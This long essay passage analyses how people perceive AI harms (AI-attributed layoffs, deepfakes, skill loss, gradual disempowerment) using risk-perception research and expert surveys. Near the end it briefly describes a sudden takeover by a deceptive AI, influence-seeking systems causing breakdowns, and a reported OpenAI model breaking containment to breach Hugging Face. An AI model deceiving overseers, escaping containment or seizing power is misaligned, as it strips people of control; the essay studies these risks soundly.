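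Employers sometimes publicly attribute job cuts to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, more than 16 times October's figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

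From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total job cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510. AI's share therefore rose from just under 5% to about 21%.

Some of that rise may reflect a change in how employers explain layoffs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), warns that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) says that the labour data do not support the employers' explanation. A company that overhired has a motive to describe its layoffs as modernisation, so these counts are better evidence of how often the public hears that AI has taken jobs than of how many it has taken.

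Signal value depends on what the public hears. By now, another AI layoff at a software company may be more like another train wreck, bad for those involved but not surprising. The November cuts were more newsworthy. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm points out that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for layoffs. A claims handler who had thought of AI layoffs as a problem for programmers might well change her mind.

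Nobody seems to have measured whether blaming a layoff on AI affects how secure people think other jobs are. A simple test would give two groups reports of a layoff that differ only in the stated cause, AI or falling sales, and then ask how secure they think other people's jobs are.

In an unusual case, Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The cuts may be gradual, and most of the people who will lose their jobs do not yet know it, but the plan has a specific employer, size and deadline. A slow loss of jobs can evidently have a signal event if the employer announces all of it in advance.

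Missing hires can also become news if someone adds them up. Delacroix (2026) presented the French figure under the headline *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés* ("AI steals 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates"). The headline casts AI as a thief and graduates as its victims, which gives a statistical gap the cues of intent and immorality that it lacked. It is also wrong, because the figure counts hires rather than jobs, it covers everyone aged 21 to 29 and not only graduates, and the fall in departures could account for some of it.

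### Losing out to a machine or to a person

People's reactions to job loss may also depend on whether a human or a robot takes over the work. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people generally preferred employers to replace other workers with humans rather than robots, but preferred robots when they imagined losing their own jobs. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less than being replaced by a human, although they saw it as a greater threat to their economic future.

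The likely reason is that losing out to another person invites comparison. Someone whose employer replaces her with a younger colleague may wonder what he has that she lacks, whereas few people feel humiliated because software works faster than they do. If this applies to AI, onlookers may object to workers being replaced by machines more than the workers themselves feel insulted by it. That could weaken protest from the people with the most reason to protest. Their fear about the future counteracts this effect, and a stated preference is much milder than outrage.

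None of this applies neatly to a graduate who is never hired, because she doesn't see a machine take her job. She applies, hears nothing and may well assume that a better candidate got the post, even if the firm cancelled it and gave the work to an AI system. Her self-esteem would then suffer as if she had lost to a person, without the anger she might feel if she knew about the AI system.

### Ten thousand jobs, lost in two ways

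Suppose an insurer dismisses 10,000 people in one day and says that AI will do their work. In another country of similar size, employers decide over the course of a year not to open 10,000 junior posts because AI can do the work. The table shows how the public would probably see each case, though no survey has tested this comparison.

| Quality | 10,000 jobs cut in a day | 10,000 vacancies never opened |
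|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Has: the board chose the cuts | Mostly lacks: thousands of managers each saved one salary |
| Immoral | Partly: the firm seems to have broken faith with its staff | Mostly lacks: few people think a firm owes a stranger a job |
| Immediate | Has | Has, though few people notice |
| Abrupt | Has | Lacks |
| Fatal consequences | Lacks | Lacks |
| Catastrophic potential | Has, if the scale asks about harm instead of deaths | Lacks on the same wording |
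| Involuntary exposure | Has | Has |
| Lack of control | Has: good work may not save anyone | Partly: applicants can try elsewhere |
| Unfair distribution | Has, and plainly: staff lose pay and the firm keeps the savings | Has, but it takes a comparison of age groups to see it |
| Threat to future generations | Mostly lacks | Partly: later groups of graduates may face the same shortage |
| Unobservable effects | Lacks | Has |
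| Delayed effects | Mostly lacks | Partly: the damage to a career may show years later |
| Not known to those exposed | Mostly lacks: the firm told them why | Has |
| Not known to science | Partly: AI may be a pretext | Has |
| Newness | Partly | Partly |

The layoff has three of the four alarm cues and part of the fourth, while immediacy is the only one the missing vacancies clearly have. The missing vacancies rate higher on most qualities of the unknown dimension, but this would do little to offset the difference. They rate higher on only one component of dread, the threat to future generations.

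Even the graduates who would have filled the missing vacancies can't know who they are. If 50,000 graduates would have competed for the 10,000 posts, each has lost a one-in-five chance of getting one. But 40,000 would have missed out anyway, and no graduate can show that she is one of the 10,000 who would have been hired. The insurer's former employees can identify themselves and each other from their dismissal letters.

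The loss would also be very hard to find in monthly statistics, because 10,000 vacancies over a year is only about 830 a month. In November, American employers shed 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, an error of 96,000 in a single month. The French estimate implies a loss of 10,000 permanent hires about every seven weeks, and researchers needed several years of administrative records to find it.

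A stronger reaction to the layoff would be partly reasonable. The insurer's staff rely on their pay to cover rent and mortgages, while the graduates miss out on income they never had. Many of the staff may also live in the same town, where shops lose business and house prices fall. To make a fair comparison, researchers would have to tell participants how much money each group loses, or they would confuse the effect of suddenness with the effect of greater hardship.

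A leaked memo could bring the reactions closer together. If it showed that a large employer had told its managers not to fill any junior post that AI could cover, people could trace the missing vacancies at that firm to a particular decision-maker and date. Graduates who had applied there would know whom to ask about the decision, though they still would not know which of them would have been hired.

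## Epistemic decline

Unlike an unemployed graduate, a reader whose judgement has worsened may not know he has lost anything, because he would need good judgement to notice. But this problem affects only one of the two parts of epistemic decline, and people are likely to see the two very differently.

One part of epistemic decline is polluted information, which includes fakes, mass-produced falsehoods and the gradual loss of facts that nearly everyone accepts. Often someone causes it deliberately, as when a campaign tries to embarrass an opponent. The other part is weakening skills and judgement, as when a reader stops checking a chatbot's answers. Nobody plans this. It happens because people choose to use a product that helps them. The two parts can make each other worse, since a reader who no longer checks is easier to fool.

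### Polluted information

Only the entry on control in this profile comes from asking people.

| Quality | Does polluted information have it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread | Not known | Nobody has asked |
| Fatal consequences | Mostly lacks | Inferred: a false health claim can kill, but most falsehoods don't |
| Catastrophic potential | Partly | Inferred: one fake can reach millions in a day, but shared facts erode slowly |
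| Lack of control | Mostly lacks, by people's own account | Measured: people tend to think they can spot false news themselves |
| Involuntary exposure | Has | Inferred: few people choose to be deceived |
| Unfair distribution | Has | Inferred: the author gains, and the target and the audience lose |
| Threat to future generations | Partly | Inferred: distrust may outlast the people who caused it |
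| Unobservable effects | Partly | Inferred: people notice crude fakes and miss good ones |
| Delayed effects | Partly | Inferred: a fake can mislead at once, while general distrust takes years |
| Not known to those exposed | Partly | Inferred: people know that fakes exist, but not which ones have fooled them |
| Not known to science | Has | Inferred: researchers dispute how much harm misinformation does |
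| Newness | Partly | Inferred: lies are old, but cheap and lifelike fake video is new |
| Intentional | Has for fakes, lacks for chatbots' mistakes | Inferred: someone makes a fake in order to deceive |
| Immoral | Has for fakes | Inferred: nearly everyone condemns lying |
| Immediate | Has | Inferred: fakes are already in circulation |
| Abrupt | Partly | Inferred: a fake appears on a particular day, but trust declines gradually |

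AI-made content became common in American politics in 2026. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70% of them carried no notice that they used AI. Campaigns had spent over $137 million on the videos, compared with less than $50,000 on AI-made ads in 2024. Spending later reached $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

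Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so an unlabelled video isn't necessarily false. The 70% figure measures how often campaigns didn't tell voters they had used AI, which was more often than they deceived them.

The true share without a label may well be higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, so labelled ads were easier to find. Suppose that 154 of the 220 videos had no label, and that the researchers had found every labelled video but only half of the unlabelled ones. The true share without a label would then be

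308 ÷ (308 + 66) ≈ 82%

The researchers also followed news reports about AI ads. Relying on these reports could have had the opposite effect if journalists wrote mostly about unlabelled fakes. Either way, the group considers its list an undercount, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

These figures measure polluted information and don't show whether voters' own judgement has weakened. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg about a slower effect, in which voters who don't know what to believe decide to believe nothing. No single person would have caused that loss of trust, even if each fake that contributed to it had a single author.

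### The belief that only others are fooled

People generally think misinformation affects others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, asked roughly 600 people in Britain and the United States how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could identify false news. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans rated themselves 5.13 on average, their friends and family 4.17, and people in general 3.27. The British averages were almost the same. Across the surveys, 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves.

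Altay and Acerbi found that participants who saw a bigger gap between their own vulnerability to misinformation and other people's also considered misinformation more dangerous. The correlation was 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. This gap predicted perceived danger more reliably than the other four factors they tested, but all five together explained only 10% of the differences between people.

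The questions about danger help to explain how this belief can raise concern without raising fear. They were about whether misinformation was a problem for the country, a problem for democracy and a threat to society. People who think the public is gullible have good reason to answer yes to all three. If they also trust their own ability to spot a fake, they have little reason to feel threatened themselves.

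A sense of control therefore relates differently to worry about misinformation than to fear of a hazard like flying. Nervous passengers are afraid partly because they can do nothing to avoid a crash. But people who were more confident in their own ability to spot misinformation were slightly *more* worried about it (correlations of 0.14 and 0.16), probably because they worried that other people couldn't spot it.

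Deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings of people) produce a similar gap. For *Support for deepfake regulation*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023. Participants rated the influence of deepfakes on the Swiss population's opinions at 4.70, but on their own opinions at 3.53. They also rated the risks to journalism (5.81) and politics (4.98) above the risk to individuals (4.10), which included risks to privacy.

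Participants who think they are harder to fool than average may be right. Half of those in Altay and Acerbi's surveys had at least a bachelor's degree, and all of them were used to answering questions online. But people can easily believe this whether or not it's true. Kazun (2026) found that people who follow the news less think they are safer because they see fewer fakes, while more educated people also consider themselves better protected. Some people took "others" to mean the young, while some took it to mean the elderly or residents of small towns, so an average gap between self and others can be hard to interpret.

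The gap may also be closing as fakes improve. For *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised that it easily influenced them too. If larger surveys confirm this, the control entry in the profile will have to change, and the personal threat could start to feel more real.

For now, concern about misinformation seems to spread more easily than it turns into demands for action. In a second pair of surveys by Altay and Acerbi, people who considered misinformation more dangerous were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about it. In Switzerland, support for regulating deepfakes was fairly high, but the belief that deepfakes influence others predicted that support only weakly (standardised coefficient 0.07). One would expect this combination from people who see a problem for society but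 don't feel at risk themselves. It would also fit the Clearer Thinking survey, where participants worried more about society than about themselves.

Warnings about misinformation can also add to the general distrust they warn about. Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes an experiment during the 2022 American midterms. Participants who read messages about online misinformation became less satisfied with democracy than a control group, even when the messages said that misinformation was fairly rare. Altay and Acerbi cite another study in which alarming stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos too.

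### Weakening skills and judgement

No researcher seems to have asked people to rate a decline in their own skills on the classic scales, so this whole profile is inferred.

| Quality | Do weakening skills have it? | Inferred from |
|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread | Not known | No close enough hazard has a rating |
| Fatal consequences | Mostly lacks | Poor judgement seldom kills, except in work such as medicine |
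| Catastrophic potential | Mostly lacks | People lose skills separately, though an AI outage could expose many losses at once |
| Lack of control | Partly | Users can do the work themselves, but only if they see a reason to |
| Involuntary exposure | Mostly lacks | People choose to use AI, unless a school or employer requires it |
| Unfair distribution | Mostly lacks | The person who saves the effort also loses the practice |
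| Threat to future generations | Partly | Children may never learn skills that their parents are losing |
| Unobservable effects | Has | AI help hides the loss for as long as it lasts |
| Delayed effects | Partly | Experiments find effects within minutes, but a lasting loss would take longer |
| Not known to those exposed | Has | People misjudge how well they do with AI |
| Not known to science | Has | Short experiments disagree, and long ones are missing |
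| Newness | Partly | Calculators also replaced practice, but in a much narrower range of tasks |
| Intentional | Lacks | Neither the user nor, usually, the company wants the loss |
| Immoral | Mostly lacks | People condemn cheating, but not convenience |
| Immediate | Partly | Any loss may have begun, but its cost may come years later |
| Abrupt | Lacks | No single use does much damage |

Alcohol is probably the closest match among the hazards on the original list. The 2013 participants considered drinking one of the most voluntary and controllable risks, and thought it killed people one at a time. Alcohol also impairs drinkers' ability to judge whether they have had too much. Unlike weakening skills, though, drinking causes hangovers that remind people of the harm, and deaths that can be counted. On these grounds, weakening skills would probably score low on dread and high on unknown, as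 food colouring did.

### What the experiments found

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that give some people AI help and then take it away. In a reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked through a set of problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone did the last three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the others. The AI group also skipped more problems. The series of experiments had 1,222 participants in total. About ten minutes of help was enough to produce the effect, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and thinking. The effect was strongest among people who had asked for answers instead of hints.

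That review also covers two experiments on learning. In one, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48%. When those students took an exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. In the other experiment, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size would put the average developer with AI help at about the 23rd percentile of the group without it.

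Other trials found gains. *StudentBench* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,383 participants in which an hour with an AI tutor improved scores on the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools, as much as an hour with a human tutor did. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools teachers had designed for their own classes. One tutor let students lead and withheld the final answer, and a programming assistant explained errors but would not write graded code.

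The tool's design may explain some of the disagreement. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. Their later performance depended more on how much they had still reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. However, participants chose when to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more.

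All these studies test whether AI affects how people learn something or how they perform minutes later, but the reader with the chatbot lost a habit he already had. The best-known evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study at several centres, where doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study only compared two periods, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could have contributed to it.

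Surveys provide weaker evidence. In one survey of 666 people, those who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) provides some direct evidence against a loss of ability. In its randomised experiment, people who had used AI did no worse after losing access to it, and those with less education did modestly better. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they tested memory more than ability.

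Together, the experiments make it likely that people learn less when AI gives them answers. It is much less certain that AI erodes skills they already have. No study has yet established a lasting loss. This uncertainty justifies the "not known to science" entry, and people who would rather not worry can reasonably cite it.

### Why people may not notice

Skill loss differs from most hidden harms because using AI can make people feel more capable. The high-school students saw their practice grades rise by almost half while learning less. Such a student sees evidence of progress after every session and no sign of trouble until the exam.

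Adults make similar mistakes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people scored higher on logical reasoning with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. The error predates chatbots. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners tend to overestimate their understanding whenever they practise with support that they won't have in the test. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) draws one explanation from several studies: people normally check their work when it feels difficult, and a quick, fluent answer removes that feeling.

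Institutions can miss the loss too. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) covers about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. After ChatGPT appeared, grades in courses that relied on take-home work rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to other courses. The researchers concluded that AI was replacing students' effort without a matching improvement in their skills. A university that looked only at grades would have thought teaching had improved.

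This complicates the question of control. A questionnaire that asks whether people can avoid the harm through skill or diligence would probably get a confident yes, because anyone can close the chatbot and do the work. But people use that control only if they think something is wrong, and the person who most needs to act has the least reason to. (A smoker, by contrast, can ignore the warning on the packet but has at least seen it.)

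Other people may notice the decline first. A teacher can see that a student's essays no longer match what he says in class, and a manager can see that a new analyst is lost when the system goes down. People might well come to think that AI weakens everyone's judgement except their own, as they do with misinformation, though nobody seems to have tested this. There is a hint of it in work on image generators by Oppenlaender and others, cited by Li and colleagues, in which people knew about risks to society, such as lost jobs, but overlooked legal risks to themselves.

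### What could serve as a signal event

Political deepfakes seem an obvious example of AI's epistemic harms. In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. PolitiFact reported on six more AI-made ads, from Citizens for Sanity, that showed a lifelike Talarico at events that never happened. Such fakes are abrupt and intentional, and most people would consider them immoral.

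Deepfakes lead people to think about fraud. Talarico responded that his opponents were lying about a candidate, and pointed to legislation he had supported to ban deepfakes. Both are sensible reactions to a dishonest ad. Neither would help a reader who has stopped checking what he reads, and a voter could be furious with Paxton without suspecting that her own judgement had changed. Repetition also reduces a fake's signal value, because after 220 AI-made videos, one more is not much of a surprise.

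An event would draw attention to the slow decline only if it revealed a general condition and not just one culprit. The first event below is real and the others are invented. The conclusions are guesses about how people would react.

| Event | What people would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| A campaign releases a fake video of its opponent | That campaign lies |
| Thousands of people ignore a real flood warning because they think it is a fake | We can no longer warn each other |
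| A hospital's AI system fails for a week, and its doctors miss tumours they would once have found | Experts have lost skills we depend on |
| Students do far worse than those of ten years ago on a national exam without AI | Schools have let children stop learning |

The last three events would each make a hidden loss visible. Two of them would also put lives at risk, which declining skills seldom do. The exam is the only one governments could arrange without waiting for an accident, but they would need to compare its results with those from before people used AI.

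The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 is a precedent for sudden alarm about education. Americans had known vaguely about Soviet advances in science for years, but within a year of the launch Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into schools and universities. Sputnik worked as a signal because it came from a rival and suggested that a nuclear missile could follow. A disappointing exam result would involve neither a rival nor a military threat, though a government might supply the rival by comparing its students with another country's.

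Polluted information also makes people less likely to believe any signal. People responded to Sputnik because they believed it was in orbit. The flood warning in the table failed because people assumed it was fake, and they could dismiss a report about falling exam scores or any other hazard for the same reason.

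## Loss of human agency

A society that distrusts every report would struggle to notice that its people were losing influence over the institutions that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss gradual disempowerment and argue it could become permanent even if every AI system did what its users asked.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why markets and governments mostly give people what they want. One is that people steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The other is that firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people may protect them more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it.

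Take an ordinary purchase such as a coffee. Customers can afford it because somebody pays them to work, and when the paper appeared in January 2025, about 60% of American output had gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Job loss is therefore one channel of agency loss. A government could come to need its citizens less in a similar way:

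1. Companies replace staff with AI systems because their competitors are doing so.
2. The government collects less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI.
3. It has less to gain from educating its citizens or keeping them content.
4. It automates its offices, police and army, which leaves fewer people who could refuse an order.
5. Citizens who object find that strikes and protests no longer put much pressure on it.

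Managers and ministers could bring about these changes for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival country, even if nobody wants the final result.

The closest precedent is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states depend less on their citizens and so are less accountable to them. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they offer little evidence about the effects of automating the police and army.

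Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The argument holds only if votes also lose their influence, perhaps because politicians come to rely on AI systems for advice on what the law is and how to change it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, but they support the prediction with reasoning and historical comparisons, without data.

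Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, could deepen the loss of human agency. People could still buy coffee, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

People might also have little to complain about for a long time. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. Public services could improve and crime could fall while officials understood less of what their own systems decided.

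### Choosing each step without choosing the result

People can control every step and still have no control over where the steps lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies can each save $1 million by letting AI systems make their main decisions. Each company that does so weakens human oversight in a way that costs the 1,000 companies $3 million in total, or $3,000 each. Whatever the others do, a company that delegates gains

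$1,000,000 − $3,000 = $997,000

But if all 1,000 delegate, each company also pays for everyone else's choice, and ends up with

$1,000,000 − 1,000 × $3,000 = −$2,000,000

The companies would all have been better off if none had delegated, yet a company that holds back alone gives up $997,000 and still bears nearly all of the damage. A law or an agreement could solve this, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that restrictions would last, because countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not, and firms gain more from evading a rule the more it costs them.

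The same manager could therefore give two answers to the classic question about control, because she can decide how much her own firm delegates to AI but has almost no influence over how much the economy as a whole delegates.

### A profile that depends on the question

Most cues in the profile show the same split. The table has separate entries for one step, taken from the office that processes benefit claims, and for the end state. All the entries are inferred from how the harm works.

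| Quality | One step: staff stop reading claims in full | End state: people permanently lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread | Probably lacks: it feels like time saved | Not known, though it has several qualities that go with dread |
| Fatal consequences | Mostly lacks | Partly: it could end in extinction, but also in comfort without power |
| Catastrophic potential | Lacks | Has, if the scale asks how many people it affects |
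| Lack of control | Lacks for the office, which can go back to reading | Has: no individual could reverse it |
| Involuntary exposure | Lacks for the staff, has for the claimants | Has |
| Unfair distribution | Partly: the office saves money and claimants bear the errors | Partly: owners of AI may gain at first, but could lose influence too |
| Threat to future generations | Lacks | Has |
| Unobservable effects | Partly: a manager could time the staff, but may not think to | Has: elections and signatures could carry on as before |
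| Delayed effects | Partly: an error may surface months later | Has: it could come decades after the early steps |
| Not known to those exposed | Has: claimants do not see how the office decides | Has |
| Not known to science | Partly: researchers could measure the errors | Has: researchers dispute whether it would happen |
| Newness | Partly: officials have always signed things unread | Has: no society has been through it |
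| Intentional | Partly: staff choose to save time, not to give up power | Lacks: nobody has to plan it |
| Immoral | Partly: the staff neglect a duty to claimants | Partly: people may find the result wrong without finding a wrongdoer |
| Immediate | Has: an office can do this today | Lacks |
| Abrupt | Lacks | Lacks |

Nearly everything dreadful about agency loss belongs to the end state, in which humanity has no influence. That outcome is distant and may never happen. People can see only the steps that might lead there, such as a colleague approving a claim without reading it, which looks like a shortcut. To be alarmed, a person would have to connect that step to the end state through a long argument about taxes, competition and consent.

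The loadings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey give an idea of how much the wording could matter. Suppose that asking about the end state instead of a step raised the ratings for gut-level dread, catastrophic potential and involuntary exposure by one standard deviation each, and lowered the rating for control by the same amount. The dread score would rise by

(0.90 + 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.88) ÷ 3.31 ≈ 0.99

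or about one standard deviation. If each rating moved by two standard deviations, a hazard with an average dread score would go about two-thirds of the way to nuclear power. The size of the shift is a guess, but two careful researchers could easily place agency loss on different halves of the map because they had described it differently.

In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, Germans gave high risk ratings to AI making political decisions and to AI escaping human control. These ratings measure concern about an end state. They do not show how people would rate the steps leading to it, or how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives.

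### Compared with a sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, an AI system with its own goals seizes power, perhaps after a period of deception. People could end up in the same position as after gradual disempowerment. The threat to future generations and the lack of control would then be as great as in the gradual case, so any difference in how alarmed people are would have to come from how the loss happened. These entries are also inferred.

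| Quality | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Has: a hostile system plans it | Lacks: firms and governments pursue ordinary goals |
| Immoral | Has: it involves deceit and perhaps violence | Partly: lobbying against safeguards may offend people, but convenience does not |
| Immediate | Lacks, unless people think it is close | Partly: early steps can happen now, but the worst harm comes later |
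| Abrupt | Has: power changes hands quickly | Lacks |
| Fatal consequences | Has, in the best-known versions | Partly |
| Catastrophic potential | Has: it strikes everyone at once | Partly: it affects everyone, but at different times |
| Unobservable effects | Partly: the system may hide its preparations, but people would notice the seizure | Has |

Gilbert's theory predicts much more alarm about a takeover than about gradual disempowerment, because only a takeover involves a hostile agent and an event, even though gradual disempowerment is slightly more immediate. The closest survey comparison does not show more *concern* about a takeover. In the Clearer Thinking survey, Americans ranked ceding control to AI systems above superintelligence, though the two may be too close to rank reliably, and superintelligence is not the same as a takeover. A fairer test would describe the same end state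 to everyone and vary only whether a hostile system or years of delegation had caused it.

The two scenarios can also merge. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described a slow catastrophe in which AI systems that try to expand their influence eventually cause sudden breakdowns. The public might notice only the breakdowns, years after the loss of agency began.

Kulveit has observed that readers tend to shift their attention from the gradual argument to more familiar AI risks. This is anecdotal, and he may remember the readers who missed his point better than those who understood it. But news coverage also tends to focus on events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a study of 24 AI risks, several of them slow, and linked it to the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI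 platform Hugging Face. Journalists can report an escape as a recent event, but there is no such event to report when a benefits office gradually reads less of each file.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

The study Axios covered, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

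The whole panel chose the top concerns, but only people with expertise in a given risk rated its severity. They spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The limits and ranges in the table are inferred from a risk's absence from the study's lists of the highest-rated risks.

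| Risk | Rank as a top concern | Mean severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe with cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1st (26.8% chose it) | 3.49 | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 2nd (23.5%) | 3.47 | 11% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Joint 4th (21.6%) | 3.44 at most | 5% to 10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 8th | 20th of the 24 risks | 5% to 10% |
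| Loss of human agency | Below the top five | 3.44 at most | 5% to 10% |

About as many experts were worried about loss of consensus reality, the risk that people stop sharing a common set of facts, as about dangerous AI capabilities, though it was not among the five most severe risks. The gap was much wider for overreliance, which ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. The study suggests that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things that the severity scale did not measure. The results cannot be used to separate these explanations, because different groups of people answered the questions about concern and severity.

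Part of the gap could come from averaging. Suppose a risk has a 90% chance of causing minor harm (2) and a 10% chance of catastrophe (5). Its mean severity is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3

which is lower than the 3 for a risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, a level that stops at 99 casualties. An expert could sensibly worry more about the risk with the lower score. One participant's comment on loss of agency has roughly this shape. The expert expected frequent minor harms from people who delegate badly, but kept a 10% chance of catastrophe, citing gradual disempowerment. A mean score mixes the step and the end state together.

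The severity scale is also poorly suited to slow harms. It covers ten kinds of damage, including deaths, financial losses and harm to democratic norms, but has no category for lost judgement or autonomy. It stops at 2030, and gradual disempowerment could take much longer. Overreliance's low rank is therefore poor evidence that experts consider a slow loss of agency minor. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it during the few years when preventing the worst outcomes would still be possible.

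The study's definition of agency loss covers people who hand key decisions to AI, feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled", which overlaps with weakened judgement. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues concerns a wider loss of human influence over economies and states, which falls partly under the study's category of power centralisation. The study refers to their gradual disempowerment argument when it discusses risks that stay high even with safeguards, including power centralisation.

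Some of the published comments fit Kulveit's anecdote about attention. One expert, when asked how severe agency loss would be, wrote mainly about suicides linked to heavy chatbot use, which are a grave but much more familiar harm. The study published only a few selected comments on each risk, so readers cannot tell from them how common such answers were.

### Who has control

The experts also disagreed about who could prevent agency loss. One held users primarily responsible, because the harm depends on how carefully they delegate. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. Both views make sense if the first expert was thinking of a single decision to delegate and the second was thinking of the system that shapes millions of such decisions.

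For most of the 24 risks, the panel rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with the risk. The study defined responsibility to include both the duty and the ability to address a risk, so these ratings give some support to the entry for lack of control in the end state. However, the ratings are experts' views, and people may feel they have more control than the experts think, especially if they choose when to open a chatbot.

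Companies that use AI have more power over the steps, but rarely discuss where those steps might lead. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks.

| Risk | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
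| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 0% |

Even in the sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to loss of agency, only 10% of the companies mentioned it. One likely reason is legal, since discrimination has identifiable victims who can sue, but an office reading less of each file gives nobody grounds to sue. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and leave out those that fall on the public. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed.

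This silence makes it harder for agency loss to become news. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, along with AI's role in courts and lawmaking. If companies published such figures every year, a sharp rise would give people a number and a date to react to. But the figures would have to separate the decisions people really make from those they only sign, because the staff in the benefits office still sign every page.
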